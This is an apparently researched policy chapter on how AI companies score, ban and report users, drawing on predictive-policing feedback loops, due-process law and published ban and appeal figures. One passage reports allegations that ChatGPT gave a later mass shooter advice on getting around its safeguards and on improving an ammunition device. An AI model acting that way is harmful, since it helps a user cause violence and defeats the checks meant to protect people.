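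O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, described the ban in a letter to Canada's AI minister. In June 2025 an automated system detected the account, and human reviewers considered whether it had broken the rules and whether to tell the police. The company closed the account but did not report it, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". The letter does not describe the conversations, but Mother Jones (2026) reported that they included scenarios involving gun violence and that staff debated whether to notify the police. Bond (2026) reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety in Canadian mass shooting* that one of the lawsuits against OpenAI alleges the system flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning".

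The attacker also had a second account. OpenAI has a system for spotting banned users who return, but O'Leary wrote that the company found this account only after police released the attacker's name. O'Leary does not say when the account was opened, but Bond and The Canadian Press both report that she created it after the ban. OpenAI had correctly identified someone who went on to kill, but banning her did not keep her off ChatGPT.

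The plaintiffs and OpenAI dispute who decided not to call the police. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI's investigators saw a credible threat and recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), but that staff responsible for public relations and policy overruled them. OpenAI denies that public relations or politics played any part. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologised for the failure to alert the police.

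More evidence may soon be public. On 3 December a US judge ordered that the chat logs be released on 8 December, except for conversations about weapons and explosives. Mother Jones has reported, citing unnamed sources, that ChatGPT gave the attacker advice on getting around its safeguards and on improving an ammunition device. OpenAI has gone to court to challenge a demand by British Columbia's privacy commissioner for documents, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

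Even a ban that kept her off ChatGPT might not have prevented the attack, because people can commit shootings without a chatbot. If ChatGPT encouraged or advised her, as the lawsuits claim, a lasting ban might have helped, but she could have gone to another service. The June flag was probably more useful as a warning to someone who could intervene in person, though it is also unknown whether the police would have prevented the attack.

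### What OpenAI changed

Before the letter, OpenAI had already brought in experts in mental health, behaviour and law enforcement, and had made its criteria for reporting users more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company may report them. O'Leary wrote that under the new rules OpenAI would report the account it banned in June 2025.

She also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, periodic reviews of the thresholds in the automated systems, and better detection of banned users who return, with priority for the most dangerous. OpenAI will also direct users in distress to local support when it knows their location. This measure is closer to READI than to a police list, because a person who doesn't need a helpline number can ignore it.

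Better detection of returning users addresses the failure of the ban, and more flexible reporting treats the flag as a warning. Reporting more people will also send the police to more harmless ones, such as novelists and teenagers who will never act on their violent fantasies. Whether this is worthwhile when eight lives are at stake depends on *e*, the chance that the police do something that works, as well as on how many of the people reported are dangerous. In Chicago, officers received names without a plan and mostly just made contact. OpenAI's new arrangement gets information to the police faster, but its value will depend on what they do with it.

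One terrible case can't show how well bans work in general, because the news doesn't cover banned users who gave up their plans or were never going to hurt anyone.

### How a company could measure prevention

AI companies are in a better position to run the study that Saunders and colleagues could not. If software applies a threshold strictly, accounts just above and just below it should be similar. A company could compare thousands of accounts that peaked at 19 points with thousands that reached 20, the score at which Ines's checks began, and see which group made more harmful requests in the following months. The comparison works only if users don't know the threshold, because an informed attacker would stop at 19.

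A randomised trial would be better still. If the company doesn't know whether a delay or an identity check works better for borderline accounts, it could assign each account one or the other at random. Leaving an apparently dangerous account alone for the sake of an experiment would be much harder to justify, so trials would be most useful for the milder responses.

In both designs, the company can observe only its own service. If the identity check halves the number of harmful requests, some of the users responsible may have stopped, and others may have moved to a rival or an open-weight model. To tell these groups apart, the company would need evidence from elsewhere, such as police investigations or reports from other AI companies. Without it, a trial would probably overstate how much harm the check prevented.

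## How a score can create its own evidence

When a company acts on a risk score, it changes the data it will later use to check the score. If it reviews high-scoring accounts more often than others, it will find more misuse among them, even if their users are no more dangerous than anyone else. This is a *feedback loop*, in which acting on a score produces data that confirms it.

Suppose a company divides its users into two groups, and 1% of the users in each group misuse the model. The first group has 12 past flags and the second has 8. In each round, the company reviews 100 accounts, all from the group with more flags, and adds a flag for each misuser it finds, which is one per round on average. After ten rounds, the first group can be expected to have 22 flags, while the second still has 8.

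Anyone reading these records would think the first group was nearly three times as dangerous as the second. The second group still has 8 flags because the company stopped looking there. Rechecking the ten new flags would not reveal this problem, because none of them is a mistake.

### Loops, biased data and changed behaviour

A feedback loop is different from biased starting data. The original counts of 12 and 8 flags might reflect an old habit of watching the first group more closely. If the company had split its reviews evenly, each group would have gained about 5 flags in ten rounds, for totals of 17 and 13. The first group's share of the flags would have fallen from 60% to 57% and kept moving towards half, whereas in the loop it rises to 73%.

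A loop can also start without biased data. If both groups had started with 10 flags, the first to gain another by chance would have received every later review, and the other could never have caught up.

A score can also change what people do. If Ines learns that her ransomware questions slow down her account, she might open a second account for them, and the company might take that as a sign of evasion. She would not have opened it without the score. Reviewing more accounts would not correct this, because the company's record of what she did would be accurate.

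### Ensign's urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models police patrols with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two areas, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the officer draws a ball, puts it back and patrols the area it represents. If he discovers a crime, he adds another ball of the same colour. At first the model assumes that residents report nothing, so he adds no ball for the area he didn't visit.

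The officer visits both areas in proportion to their records, which is fairer than the company's all-or-nothing rule. But if the two areas have the same crime rate, he never learns this. The share of red balls settles at a value that depends on the starting balls and on luck. Starting with 12 red and 8 black balls, it settles at 60% on average, and between 49% and 71% about two times in three. Starting with one ball of each colour, it is equally likely to settle at any value from 0 to 100%.

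If the crime rates differ, even slightly, the urn runs away. Suppose a visit turns up a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% of the time in B. With *a* red balls and *b* black ones, the chance that the next new ball is black is

0.11*b* / (0.10*a* + 0.11*b*)

With 50 balls of each colour, this is 52.4%, which is more than the 50% that are already black. For any mixture, B's share of the new balls is larger than its share of the old ones, so its share of the total keeps rising towards 100%. B therefore ends up with all of the patrols, although it has 52.4% of the crime.

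That result describes the long run, which would be extremely long for two such similar areas. On the model's average behaviour, B's count would have to grow by a factor of about 30 billion before B had 90% of the balls. One area comes to dominate the urn much faster if the rates are further apart or if the system discards old records. Ensign and colleagues simulated two parts of Oakland, California, giving each ball a 1% chance of disappearing every day. Estimates of drug use implied that 56.7% of patrols should go to the busier area, but over 1,000 simulated days the urn converged on sending all of them there.

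Crimes that residents report reduce the error a lot, because they enter the records wherever officers are. If reported and discovered crimes count equally, and residents report at the true rate, the researchers' formula gives the busier area about 60% of patrols, close to the correct 56.7%. Ensign and colleagues stress that reports don't remove the error completely. PredPol, a commercial patrol algorithm they tested, seemed prone to runaway feedback even with many reports.

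The correction is to discount crimes the officer found only because he visited an area more often. After he discovers a crime, he draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. If 90% of the balls are red, he goes to A on 90% of days but records only 10% of the crimes he finds there. He goes to B on 10% of days and records 90% of the crimes he finds. Multiplying the two percentages gives 9% for both areas, so each area now adds balls in proportion to its crime rate.

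A company could instead divide the number of misusers it finds in each group by the number of accounts it reviewed in that group, which would give the same result without discarding anything. This would not work in the opening example, where the second group gets no reviews.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Ensign's team built on a simulation from *To predict and serve?* (Lum and Isaac, 2016). Lum and Isaac compared Oakland's drug arrests with an estimate of where drug users lived, based on a national health survey and a synthetic population matching the city's demographics. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but arrests were concentrated in two largely non-white, low-income areas, which had about 200 times as many arrests as the places outside them.

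The researchers then ran PredPol's published algorithm on the police records for every day of 2011. Like the model that Green's team fitted to Chicago's shootings, it treats each event as temporarily raising the risk of more events nearby. The algorithm would have targeted Black people at about twice the rate of white people, although their estimated rates of drug use were about equal. So far, this result shows only the effect of biased data, because the simulation did not add what the patrols found to the records.

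To test for feedback, Lum and Isaac added 20% more crimes wherever the algorithm sent officers and fed those into the next day's predictions. The algorithm became increasingly confident that crime was concentrated in the places it had already targeted. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* adds that this would happen even if the initial records were representative.

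However, the 20% is an assumption. Nobody measured how much more drug crime Oakland's officers would have found, and The Markup (2021) points out that the study did not involve actual predictions. The study shows how a loop would work if patrols lead to more discoveries, which is plausible for drug possession because police usually discover it themselves.

### Burglaries in Los Angeles

A field trial in Los Angeles found no sign that predictive patrols led to racially biased arrests. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler (2018), in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, analysed arrests from three police divisions between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map with 20 small target areas for burglary, car theft and theft from cars. Whether an algorithm or a human analyst chose the areas was decided at random, and the officers did not know which had chosen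 them.

The racial breakdown of arrests did not differ significantly between algorithm days and analyst days. Arrests within the target areas roughly doubled when the algorithm chose the areas, but the areas it chose also had more crime. The arrest rate per crime was about the same in two divisions and fell from 14.9% to 8.5% in the third.

According to The Markup, PredPol's founders carried out this research, so they had an interest in the result. The design is still much better than a simulation for learning what officers do with a map. It is less suited to detecting a feedback loop, because algorithm days and analyst days alternated at random within the same division, and any extra records officers created on an algorithm day would also have been available to the analyst.

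The Oakland and Los Angeles results don't really conflict, because the algorithm used different data in each city. Victims usually report a burglary whether or not a patrol is nearby. Brantingham and colleagues write that "pessimism may be warranted" if a system uses personal information, arrest data, or data on crimes that police have discretion over. A risk score for an AI account uses personal information, and most of its evidence comes from the company's own monitors.

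### Points for police contact

Los Angeles also had a list of named people, and its scoring rule included a loop. Operation LASER, which began in 2011, was meant to reduce gun violence by ranking people as "chronic offenders". The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Selected Los Angeles Police Department Data-Driven Policing Strategies* (2019) describes the original points system:

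| Fact about the person | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Gang member | 5 |
| On parole or probation | 5 |
| Any past arrest with a handgun | 5 |
| Any violent crime on record | 5 |
| Each "quality police contact" in the past two years | 1 |

A quality contact was a field interview that an officer had recorded on a card in connection with an incident involving a gun. Five such interviews counted as much as an arrest for a violent crime. Each police area was supposed to list at least the 12 people with the most points. Under the guidance, officers who saw someone on the list "may stop them, do a field interview, and let them go". If that interview was connected with a gun incident, it could add a point, which could help keep the person on the list.

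By August 2018 the database had 637 people. Detailed points were available for 255 of them, of whom 44% had at most one arrest for a violent crime. Most had fewer than five quality contacts, but several had between 20 and 45. Under the 2017 rules, 45 contacts added as many points as nine arrests for violent crimes.

This is good evidence that the rule could produce a loop, but not that it often did. The inspector general found that most people on the list had few, if any, actual contacts with police. When officers tried to find someone or check their compliance with parole or probation, they failed about 70% of the time. The database recorded many arrests and stops, but it was usually impossible to tell whether LASER had led to them. Some areas ignored the points and relied on officers' suggestions, and 112 people in the database had no points.

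Techdirt's *LAPD Watchdog Says Department's Data-Based Policing Is Producing Nothing But Wasted Time* (2019) describes LASER as "a feedback loop no one can escape". That goes further than the review, which could not establish the effect of being listed. The police had already proposed to stop counting contacts and gang membership and to drop the requirement for a fixed number of names, under which even quiet areas had to list 12 people. Courthouse News later reported that the department would stop collecting information on the people it thought most likely to commit crimes.

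### Arrests without convictions

The City of Chicago Office of Inspector General's *Advisory Concerning the Chicago Police Department's Predictive Risk Models* (2020) found that the department's later models counted an arrest even if police released the person without charge or a court acquitted them.

A high score could also make a later arrest more serious. It could lead to a "custom notification", part of a programme meant to warn people at risk and connect them with services. Under a police order, people who had received one could be charged more harshly if police arrested them again. An arrest that led to no conviction could therefore raise someone's score and trigger a notification, which could lead to harsher charges at the next arrest. That arrest would also count towards the score. The inspector general did not measure how often this happened.

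The loop could not have operated in full from August 2016 until January 2019, because the police did not update the scores and new arrests couldn't raise them. But the freeze was unfair in a different way, because people kept their old scores even after years without an arrest.

### Robert McDaniel

Chicago's list may have helped one of its predictions come true. In *Chicago police use 'heat list' to prevent violence*, Gorner reported that a police commander visited Robert McDaniel, aged 22, at his West Side home in the summer of 2013 and warned him not to commit any more crimes. According to Lum and Isaac, McDaniel had no violent criminal record and no recent contact with the police. He was on the list because of his connections to people involved in shootings, and the police could not tell him whether he was likely to shoot someone or get shot.

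According to Techdirt's *How Predictive Policing Got A Chicago Man Shot Twice*, which draws on a 2021 article in The Verge, officers then often stopped by the man's house and waited around the shop where he worked. Neighbours concluded that he was an informer, and he was shot on two occasions.

If the police attention led to the shootings, it made the prediction true by changing how other people treated McDaniel. This is worse than a distorted record, because the violence was real. Later versions of the list counted how many times someone had been the victim of a shooting, so the attacks would have supported a higher score.

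The model may also have been right about him from the start. People with ties like his were in more danger than average, and nobody can know whether he would have been shot without the visits. His story shows how a warning can harm the person it is supposed to protect, but one case can't show how common such harm was.

### Where AI accounts could have the same loop

An AI company that reviews flagged accounts more closely could find more problems in them, which could then keep those accounts flagged. OpenAI says that it may monitor risky accounts more, and that new risky activity prolongs its extra checks. It doesn't appear to have disclosed whether problems found only through the extra checks count as new activity.

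In the simplified points system, Ines reached 22 points and the extra checks began at 20. Suppose she does lighter work the following week, and the ordinary monitor would label 15 of her messages as risky. The checks should stop once her old points expire. But if the slower monitor labels six more messages that the ordinary one would have ignored, she has 21 points and the checks continue. A colleague who sends the same messages but starts the week with a clean record gets 15 points and no checks.

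Closer review can also help a user. If the slower monitor correctly classifies Ines's work as defensive and removes points that the ordinary monitor added by mistake, her score will fall faster than it would have without the review. The danger comes from checks that can only add points.

A second possible loop comes from using old flags as training data. If the company trains a new classifier to treat every flagged conversation as misuse, the classifier will learn that taking ransomware apart is misuse and will flag more security researchers. Those flags could then be used to train the next version. Tests could also miss the problem, since a classifier that repeats its predecessor's mistakes will look accurate when the company measures it against its predecessor's flags.

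Flags are uncertain labels even for distillation, where the evidence of coordination can be strong. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, warns in its brief *Adversarial Distillation* (2026) that each common method of copying a model also has harmless uses. For example, a developer may ask one model to grade another's answers and explain its reasoning, either to copy the grader's judgement or to test a product.

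Bans create a subtler version of this problem. Once the company bans Ines, it never sees the harmless work she would have done next month, so her record ends with the evidence against her. Ensign and colleagues note that hiring software has the same weakness, because employers learn how well someone works only if they hire them.

Third, companies may trust one another's flags. Suppose one company wrongly flags Ines and warns another. The second watches her closely because of the warning and flags her too, and the first takes this as confirmation. In the earlier example, an independent second check raised the chance that a flagged user was dangerous from 0.9% to 45%, but a second flag that only repeats the first leaves it at 0.9%.

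As a score spreads, people can also come to read it as more damning than it is. Chicago's police shared scores with the county sheriff, the mayor's office and prosecutors, although senior staff told the inspector general that no outside agency had access. People at those agencies said they had received no guidelines on how to use the scores. Even within the police, one district commander estimated that about 95% of people with a score were gang members or associates, while the police had identified 16.3% as confirmed gang members.

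### What AI companies share

AI companies exchange information about threats mainly through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded in 2023. Amazon and Meta are also members. In March 2025 all its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about weaknesses in models, threats to them, and abilities that could cause large-scale harm.

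Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information Sharing* defines threats as attempts to get unauthorised access to advanced models or to manipulate them. Its examples include "potential threat actors" and "cyber-threat indicators", but it is unclear whether these include named users. A threat actor could be a hacking group, a company or one person. An indicator is usually a technical trace such as an internet address, which might lead to one person or to dozens of tenants in the same building.

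According to Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), members may use the information they receive only for safety and security, which includes improving their detection of misuse and "threat actor profiling". The brief neither mentions named customers nor rules them out. The agreement seems well suited to an organised group that copies models through false accounts, but poorly suited to Ines, who asked about ransomware through her own account.

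The information that Frontier Model Forum members have disclosed sharing is mostly technical. *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, the Forum's February 2026 update, mentions security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. Anthropic has passed technical indicators from distillation campaigns to industry partners and the authorities. Bloomberg Law reported in April that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also use the Forum for their joint work against distillation.

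Sharing a jailbreak carries little risk for users because a company can test whether it works, but a company can't test a warning about a person in the same way. The May brief cautions that too much sharing can overwhelm companies with information that lacks context, but it does not discuss what happens to someone wrongly identified in a warning. This question will matter more as the Forum expands, since it plans to include non-member AI companies and is exploring exchanges with governments.

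### Breaking the loop

The most direct remedy is to review some accounts at random. In the opening example, the company could set aside 20 of its 100 reviews, split them evenly between the groups, and use only those to compare the groups' misuse rates. After 100 rounds, it would expect to find ten misusers in 1,000 random reviews of each group, which would suggest that the groups are about equally dangerous. It would expect to catch just as many misusers as before, because the flag counts directing its other reviews were no help in finding them. If the score were informative, the company would catch somewhat fewer misusers but would learn how well the score worked.

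When misuse is much rarer, 1,000 random reviews will probably find no misusers. The company can instead review high-scoring accounts more often, as long as every account has some chance of review and the company knows that chance. If it reviews one in ten high-scoring accounts and one in 1,000 low-scoring ones, each misuser it finds represents ten in the first group and 1,000 in the second. This is another form of Ensign's correction. But a single misuser found among the low-scoring accounts can change the estimate a lot, so the company needs many rounds of review before relying on it.

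Training only on confirmed cases would keep the false flags out of the training data. The Chicago inspector general recommended that future models treat an arrest that led to a conviction differently from one that did not. An AI company could similarly train on a flag only after someone has confirmed the misuse with evidence from outside the score, such as a victim's report. Reviewers should not see the account's score, since it might influence their judgement. Successful appeals can also supply corrections. But confirmation does not correct for uneven searching. The loop in the opening example occurred even though all ten new flags were correct.

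Old flags should also expire, so that people who stop doing risky work don't keep high scores for years. But expiry alone can strengthen a loop. If flags in the opening example lasted ten rounds, the first group would have 10 flags after ten rounds and the second would have none, because its 8 old flags would have expired and nobody would have looked for new ones. Expiry therefore works best alongside random reviews.

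A flag is harder to remove once it has been shared. When Chicago shut down its models, the inspector general told the police to delete the scores from their databases and make sure that outside agencies no longer had them, even in old emails. AI companies that share warnings about users could avoid some of this work by attaching to each warning an expiry date and the name of the company that made the original finding. A company that received the same warning from two others could then see that it had only one piece of evidence.

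## Notice, reasons and appeal

Random reviews and expiry dates make scores more reliable across thousands of accounts, but they do little for a person the company has already misjudged. She needs a way to get her record corrected.

Suppose the AI company suspends Ines's account on Friday instead of slowing it down. To put this right, she has to know that the company suspended the account (*notice*), and which rule it thinks she broke and how (*reasons*). She also needs a chance to answer, for example by sending her contract with the hospital. Someone who didn't make the original decision and can reverse it must consider her answer (*impartial review*). If she is right, the company should restore the account, remove the flags and tell anyone it warned about her (*correction*). Together, these protections are called *due process*.

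A failure at any step can undermine the others. If Ines doesn't know that the problem was ransomware, she might send proof that she lives in a supported country. If a reviewer restores her account but leaves her 22 points in place, the next risky label could trigger another suspension.

### How much process a decision needs

Full hearings are slow and expensive, so nobody gets one for every burdensome decision. The US Supreme Court set out a way to decide how much process the government owes in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976). Officials had stopped George Eldridge's disability benefits because they believed he could work again, and he argued that they owed him a hearing first. The Court weighed three factors:

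- how much the person stands to lose
- how likely the existing procedure is to get the decision wrong, and how much an additional safeguard would help
- the government's interest, including the cost of the safeguard

Eldridge lost. Officials had told him their reasons and let him reply in writing, and he could still have a full hearing afterwards, with back pay if he won. Six years earlier, in *Goldberg v. Kelly*, the Court had required a hearing before officials stopped welfare payments, because people on welfare might have nothing else to live on in the meantime.

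For an AI account, the first factor varies widely. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes can switch to another in five minutes, while Ines may lose her client. The second factor also favours Ines, because monitors easily mistake her work for crime and her contract would show that it is legitimate. A hearing would add almost nothing for 5,000 accounts that send the same prompts in turn. The third factor includes the harm a dangerous user could do while the company waits for a reply.

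A rough version of the test is that a safeguard is worth having if

d × L > K

where *d* is how much it lowers the chance of a mistaken suspension, *L* is the loss from such a mistake and *K* is the cost of the safeguard. If a mistake would cost Ines $4,000 and a short human review lowers its chance by five percentage points, the review is worth $200 to her. For someone who would lose $20, it is worth $1. Courts don't calculate like this, and the formula leaves out the value people place on being heard.

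The test suggests that a company should usually give notice and reasons before it suspends an established account, but may suspend first if an attack seems to be under way. It should then review the suspension quickly. Eldridge could later receive the payments he missed, but a refund of Ines's subscription won't bring back a client who has hired someone else.

### Three lists that people could not answer

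London's Metropolitan Police launched the Gangs Violence Matrix in 2012. It listed people as "gang nominals" and gave each an automated violence ranking of green, amber or red, according to Amnesty International UK's *What is the Gangs Matrix?* In October 2017 it listed 3,806 people, 78% of them Black. Amnesty compared this with a police figure that 27% of those responsible for serious youth violence were Black. These are different groups, so the gap isn't an exact measure of bias, but it is too large to ignore. The youngest person listed was 12. Equally Ours' *Amnesty International report* adds that 40% of those listed had no record of involvement in a violent offence in the previous two years.

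The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law in Britain, issued an enforcement notice against the police in November 2018. The investigation found that the Matrix did not clearly distinguish victims of gang crime from offenders, and that the police shared it too widely. Some boroughs also kept informal lists of people removed from the Matrix and continued to monitor them. People taken off the official list could therefore remain under suspicion without knowing it.

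The musician Awate Suleiman spent years trying to find out whether he was on the Matrix. He and the campaign group UNJUST took the police to court, and in November 2022 the police settled. They accepted that they had been running the Matrix unlawfully, in breach of the right to private life, and agreed to remove more than 1,000 people they considered low-risk. They also agreed to tell people who asked whether they were listed, unless there was a good reason not to. In February 2024 the police replaced the Matrix with a different assessment of violent offenders.

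In Pasco County, Florida, the sheriff's office scored people on their criminal histories and repeatedly sent deputies to visit the "prolific offenders". The Tampa Bay Times reported in 2020 that people gained points for being suspects and for arrests, even if prosecutors dropped the charges. Deputies also fined families for things like uncut grass. One former deputy told the newspaper that the aim was to make people's lives miserable until they moved away or sued.

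Some of them sued. By then the office had begun sending listed people a letter explaining that a risk assessment had selected them. The letter gave some notice, but the plaintiffs still had no way to contest the assessment. In December 2024 the sheriff's office paid $105,000 to settle and admitted violating the plaintiffs' constitutional rights, including the right to due process.

The third list is the US no-fly list, which 13 US citizens and permanent residents challenged in *Latif v. Holder* (2014) after airlines had refused to let them board. Each could file a complaint with the government, but it replied with a letter that neither confirmed nor denied that they were on the list, so anyone who wanted to argue their case had to guess what they were accused of.

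Judge Anna Brown applied the three *Mathews* factors. The plaintiffs stood to lose a great deal, since some had family or work overseas. The risk of error was high because the government needed only a reasonable suspicion to list someone and reviewed its decision on a one-sided record. She found that the government's interest in national security was very strong but did not justify telling people nothing. She ordered the government to devise a new procedure and suggested that it could include unclassified summaries of the reasons.

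A few months later the government told seven of the 13 that they were not on the list. Under its new procedure, US citizens and residents could learn whether they were listed and usually get a summary of the reasons. In 2019 an appeals court accepted this procedure, even though the government could still withhold some reasons and evidence. The case is useful to AI companies because the government gave partial reasons even though its secrets were at least as sensitive as a misuse monitor's thresholds.

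### A father's Google account

In 2022, Kashmir Hill reported in The New York Times on one of the best-documented disputes over a company's ban. A father in San Francisco, whom she called Mark, photographed his young son's swollen groin because a nurse had asked for pictures before a video consultation. Google's software flagged the photographs as possible child abuse, and two days later the company disabled his account.

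Mark did get a notice, which mentioned "harmful content" that might be illegal and linked to a list of possible reasons. He guessed the reason correctly and explained the infection in a request for review. A few days later, Google refused to restore the account and gave no further explanation.

The San Francisco police investigated Mark and concluded that he had committed no crime. The investigator could not reach him by phone or email because he had lost both with his Google account. Mark sent Google the police report and appealed again without success. Google told Hill that its reviewers had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark thought it was probably an innocent family moment, but nobody had asked him about it when he appealed.

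Google's system screened for very serious crimes, and human reviewers took part, but Mark's appeal still failed because he didn't know about part of the case against him and Google gave no weight to outside evidence. The 70 employees of the agricultural technology firm apparently knew even less about why Anthropic had suspended them, since the person who described the case was still guessing at the cause.

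### What the law requires of a company

*Mathews* and *Latif* don't help Ines directly, because the due process clauses of the US Constitution bind governments and an AI company is a private business. The clauses might apply if the government had forced the company to exclude her, but a company that enforces its own rules owes her only what its contract and ordinary statutes require.

US credit law shows what such a statute can look like. A lender that turns someone down because of a credit report must tell them so and name the agency that supplied the report. If the lender used a credit score, it must also disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it. The person can get a free copy of the report and dispute mistakes, which the agency usually must investigate within 30 days.

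These rules don't normally cover a company that scores customers from its own records, which is what AI companies appear to do. They might cover an outside firm that collected information about people from many sources and sold risk ratings to AI companies, depending on how those companies used the ratings.

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. One exception covers decisions that are necessary for a contract, but even then the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

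The leading case on scores is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), from the EU's Court of Justice. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving a negative assessment from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her what her score was and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the individual factors and their weights secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. This would have left her with nobody to ask for an explanation, because the lender didn't know how the score worked.

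The court rejected SCHUFA's argument. According to the National Law Review, it held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. Verfassungsblog (2023) explains that the ruling relied on a factual finding that a bank would almost always refuse a loan to someone with a low score.

If one AI company sent another a risk score for Ines and the second nearly always refused people with high scores, the first might be held responsible for the refusal. Similarly, if a human at one company approved every suspension its software recommended, a court might well treat those decisions as automated. But Article 22 protects people, not companies, and a short delay like the one Ines had in her first week is probably not significant enough to be covered.

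In 2025 the same court ruled on a case in which a phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. It held that such a person can ask for an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A company that claims a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much to disclose. AI companies that want to keep their thresholds secret could do the same.

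### Which AI services the Digital Services Act reaches

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has more detailed rules for suspended accounts, but they don't all apply to the same services. The table summarises three of the DSA's articles, using the text published by the Council of the European Union.

| Article | Services it binds | What a suspended user gets |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 17 | Hosting services, including online platforms | A specific statement of reasons, including the facts relied on, any use of automation and the ways to seek redress |
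| 20 | Online platforms, except small ones | A free complaints system for at least six months, with decisions supervised by qualified staff |
| 21 | Online platforms, except small ones | Review by a certified outside body, whose decision is not binding |

A hosting service stores information that users provide. An online platform also makes that information available to the public, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. A chatbot that stores private conversations might therefore be a hosting service but not an online platform, while a store where users publish their own customised chatbots looks much more like a platform.

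Lawyers disagree about this. In *Between search and platform*, Lorente and Gardhouse (2026) argue that ChatGPT is a hosting service that combines a search engine with features of a platform, partly because it stores users' prompts and partly because users can build and share their own versions of it, called custom GPTs. They acknowledge that scholars have not agreed on whether even an ordinary search engine is a hosting service.

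At the end of August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and called it a hybrid service. Pinsent Masons' *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* explains that OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties, including assessing systemic risks and submitting to annual independent audits. These duties may improve OpenAI's systems in general, but they don't by themselves give a banned user the rights in Articles 17, 20 and 21, because the designation doesn't settle whether private chats are covered.

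Anthropic and OpenAI have accepted that the EU Digital Services Act covers some of their services. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) applies to "some aspects" of Claude.ai. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* lists ChatGPT, ChatGPT Search, GPTs, its developer forum and the Sora video tool, and mentions rights to complain about "certain moderation decisions". OpenAI's list does not include the API, so a developer who loses API access has a weaker claim under the Act than someone who loses a public GPT.

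Whether Article 17 applies also depends on the reason for the suspension. It applies when a company objects to information the user provided, such as a request for ransomware. It is less clear that it covers someone who loses an account because of a shared payment card or an unsupported location. It also applies only to a full or partial "suspension or termination" of the service, so slower answers probably don't count.

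### Anthropic's appeal figures

Anthropic (2026) reported on its Transparency Hub that it banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and reversed 42,000 bans. The table compares these figures with those for the second half of 2025, from an earlier edition, and the second half of 2024, from Anthropic (2025).

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Reversals | Reversals per appeal | Reversals per ban |
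| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July to December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.1% |
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.4% |

The 10.6% and 0.4% figures don't show what share of Anthropic's bans are wrong. The 10.6% covers only people who appealed, and they are probably more likely to be innocent than those who didn't. The 0.4% would be the error rate only if everyone who didn't appeal was guilty, but an innocent person may have missed the email, given up, or moved to another chatbot.

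If reviewers reverse only mistaken bans, then

reversals = mistaken bans × share appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Anthropic has published the number of reversals but not the other three quantities, so the same total could result from very different error rates. These examples are made up.

| Mistaken bans | Share appealed | Share of those appeals that succeed | Reversals | Share of all bans that were mistaken |
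| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 60,000 | 80% | 87.5% | 42,000 | 0.5% |
| 200,000 | 30% | 70% | 42,000 | 1.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 10% | 42% | 42,000 | 8.8% |

Even 0.4% is a firm minimum only if reviewers are always right when they reverse a ban and the appeals concern bans from the same six months. Some reversals may not correct a mistake, because a user might supply new information, such as proof of age, that the company could not have had before.

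The Supreme Court faced the same problem in *Mathews*, where the reversal rate for disability decisions ranged from 3.3% to 58.6% depending on the denominator. The Court considered such figures relevant but warned that bare statistics rarely measure the fairness of a procedure, particularly when people can submit new evidence on appeal.

The total also includes very different kinds of accounts, since Anthropic bans people for misuse, for breaking its commercial terms and for using Claude from unsupported regions. If 11 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were fakes that a few large operators had created in bulk, and all 42,000 reversals were among the other 400,000, the company would have reversed more than 10% of its bans on ordinary users.

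The change over time is more informative than either ratio. Between the last two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, while the share of banned accounts that appealed stayed at around 3.5%. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more accounts, or it may have got better at finding mistakes or reversed a single large batch of them. The published totals don't show which explanation is right, but a breakdown by reason for the ban would help a lot. To find mistakes among people who never appealed, Anthropic would have to check a random sample of those bans, as it would to measure the precision of its score.

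### What OpenAI discloses

OpenAI publishes less about its bans. Its *Trust & transparency* page for the first half of 2026 gives figures for government requests for user data (794) and reports to a US child protection centre (126,597), but no total for bans or appeals.

OpenAI's European reports contain some enforcement data, but the categories make it hard to use. According to its cover letter for 2025, OpenAI counts some warnings as suspensions of the service, and one piece of content can lead to several recorded actions. A high number of "suspensions" could therefore include many people who never lost access.

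OpenAI has disclosed more about its procedure. In its European report for 2024, it described an automated system that tracks each account's violations and warns users that they could lose the account. Human reviewers usually identify the violations, and a person handles any appeal. This is close to the points system in Ines's example, except that a human awards most of the points.

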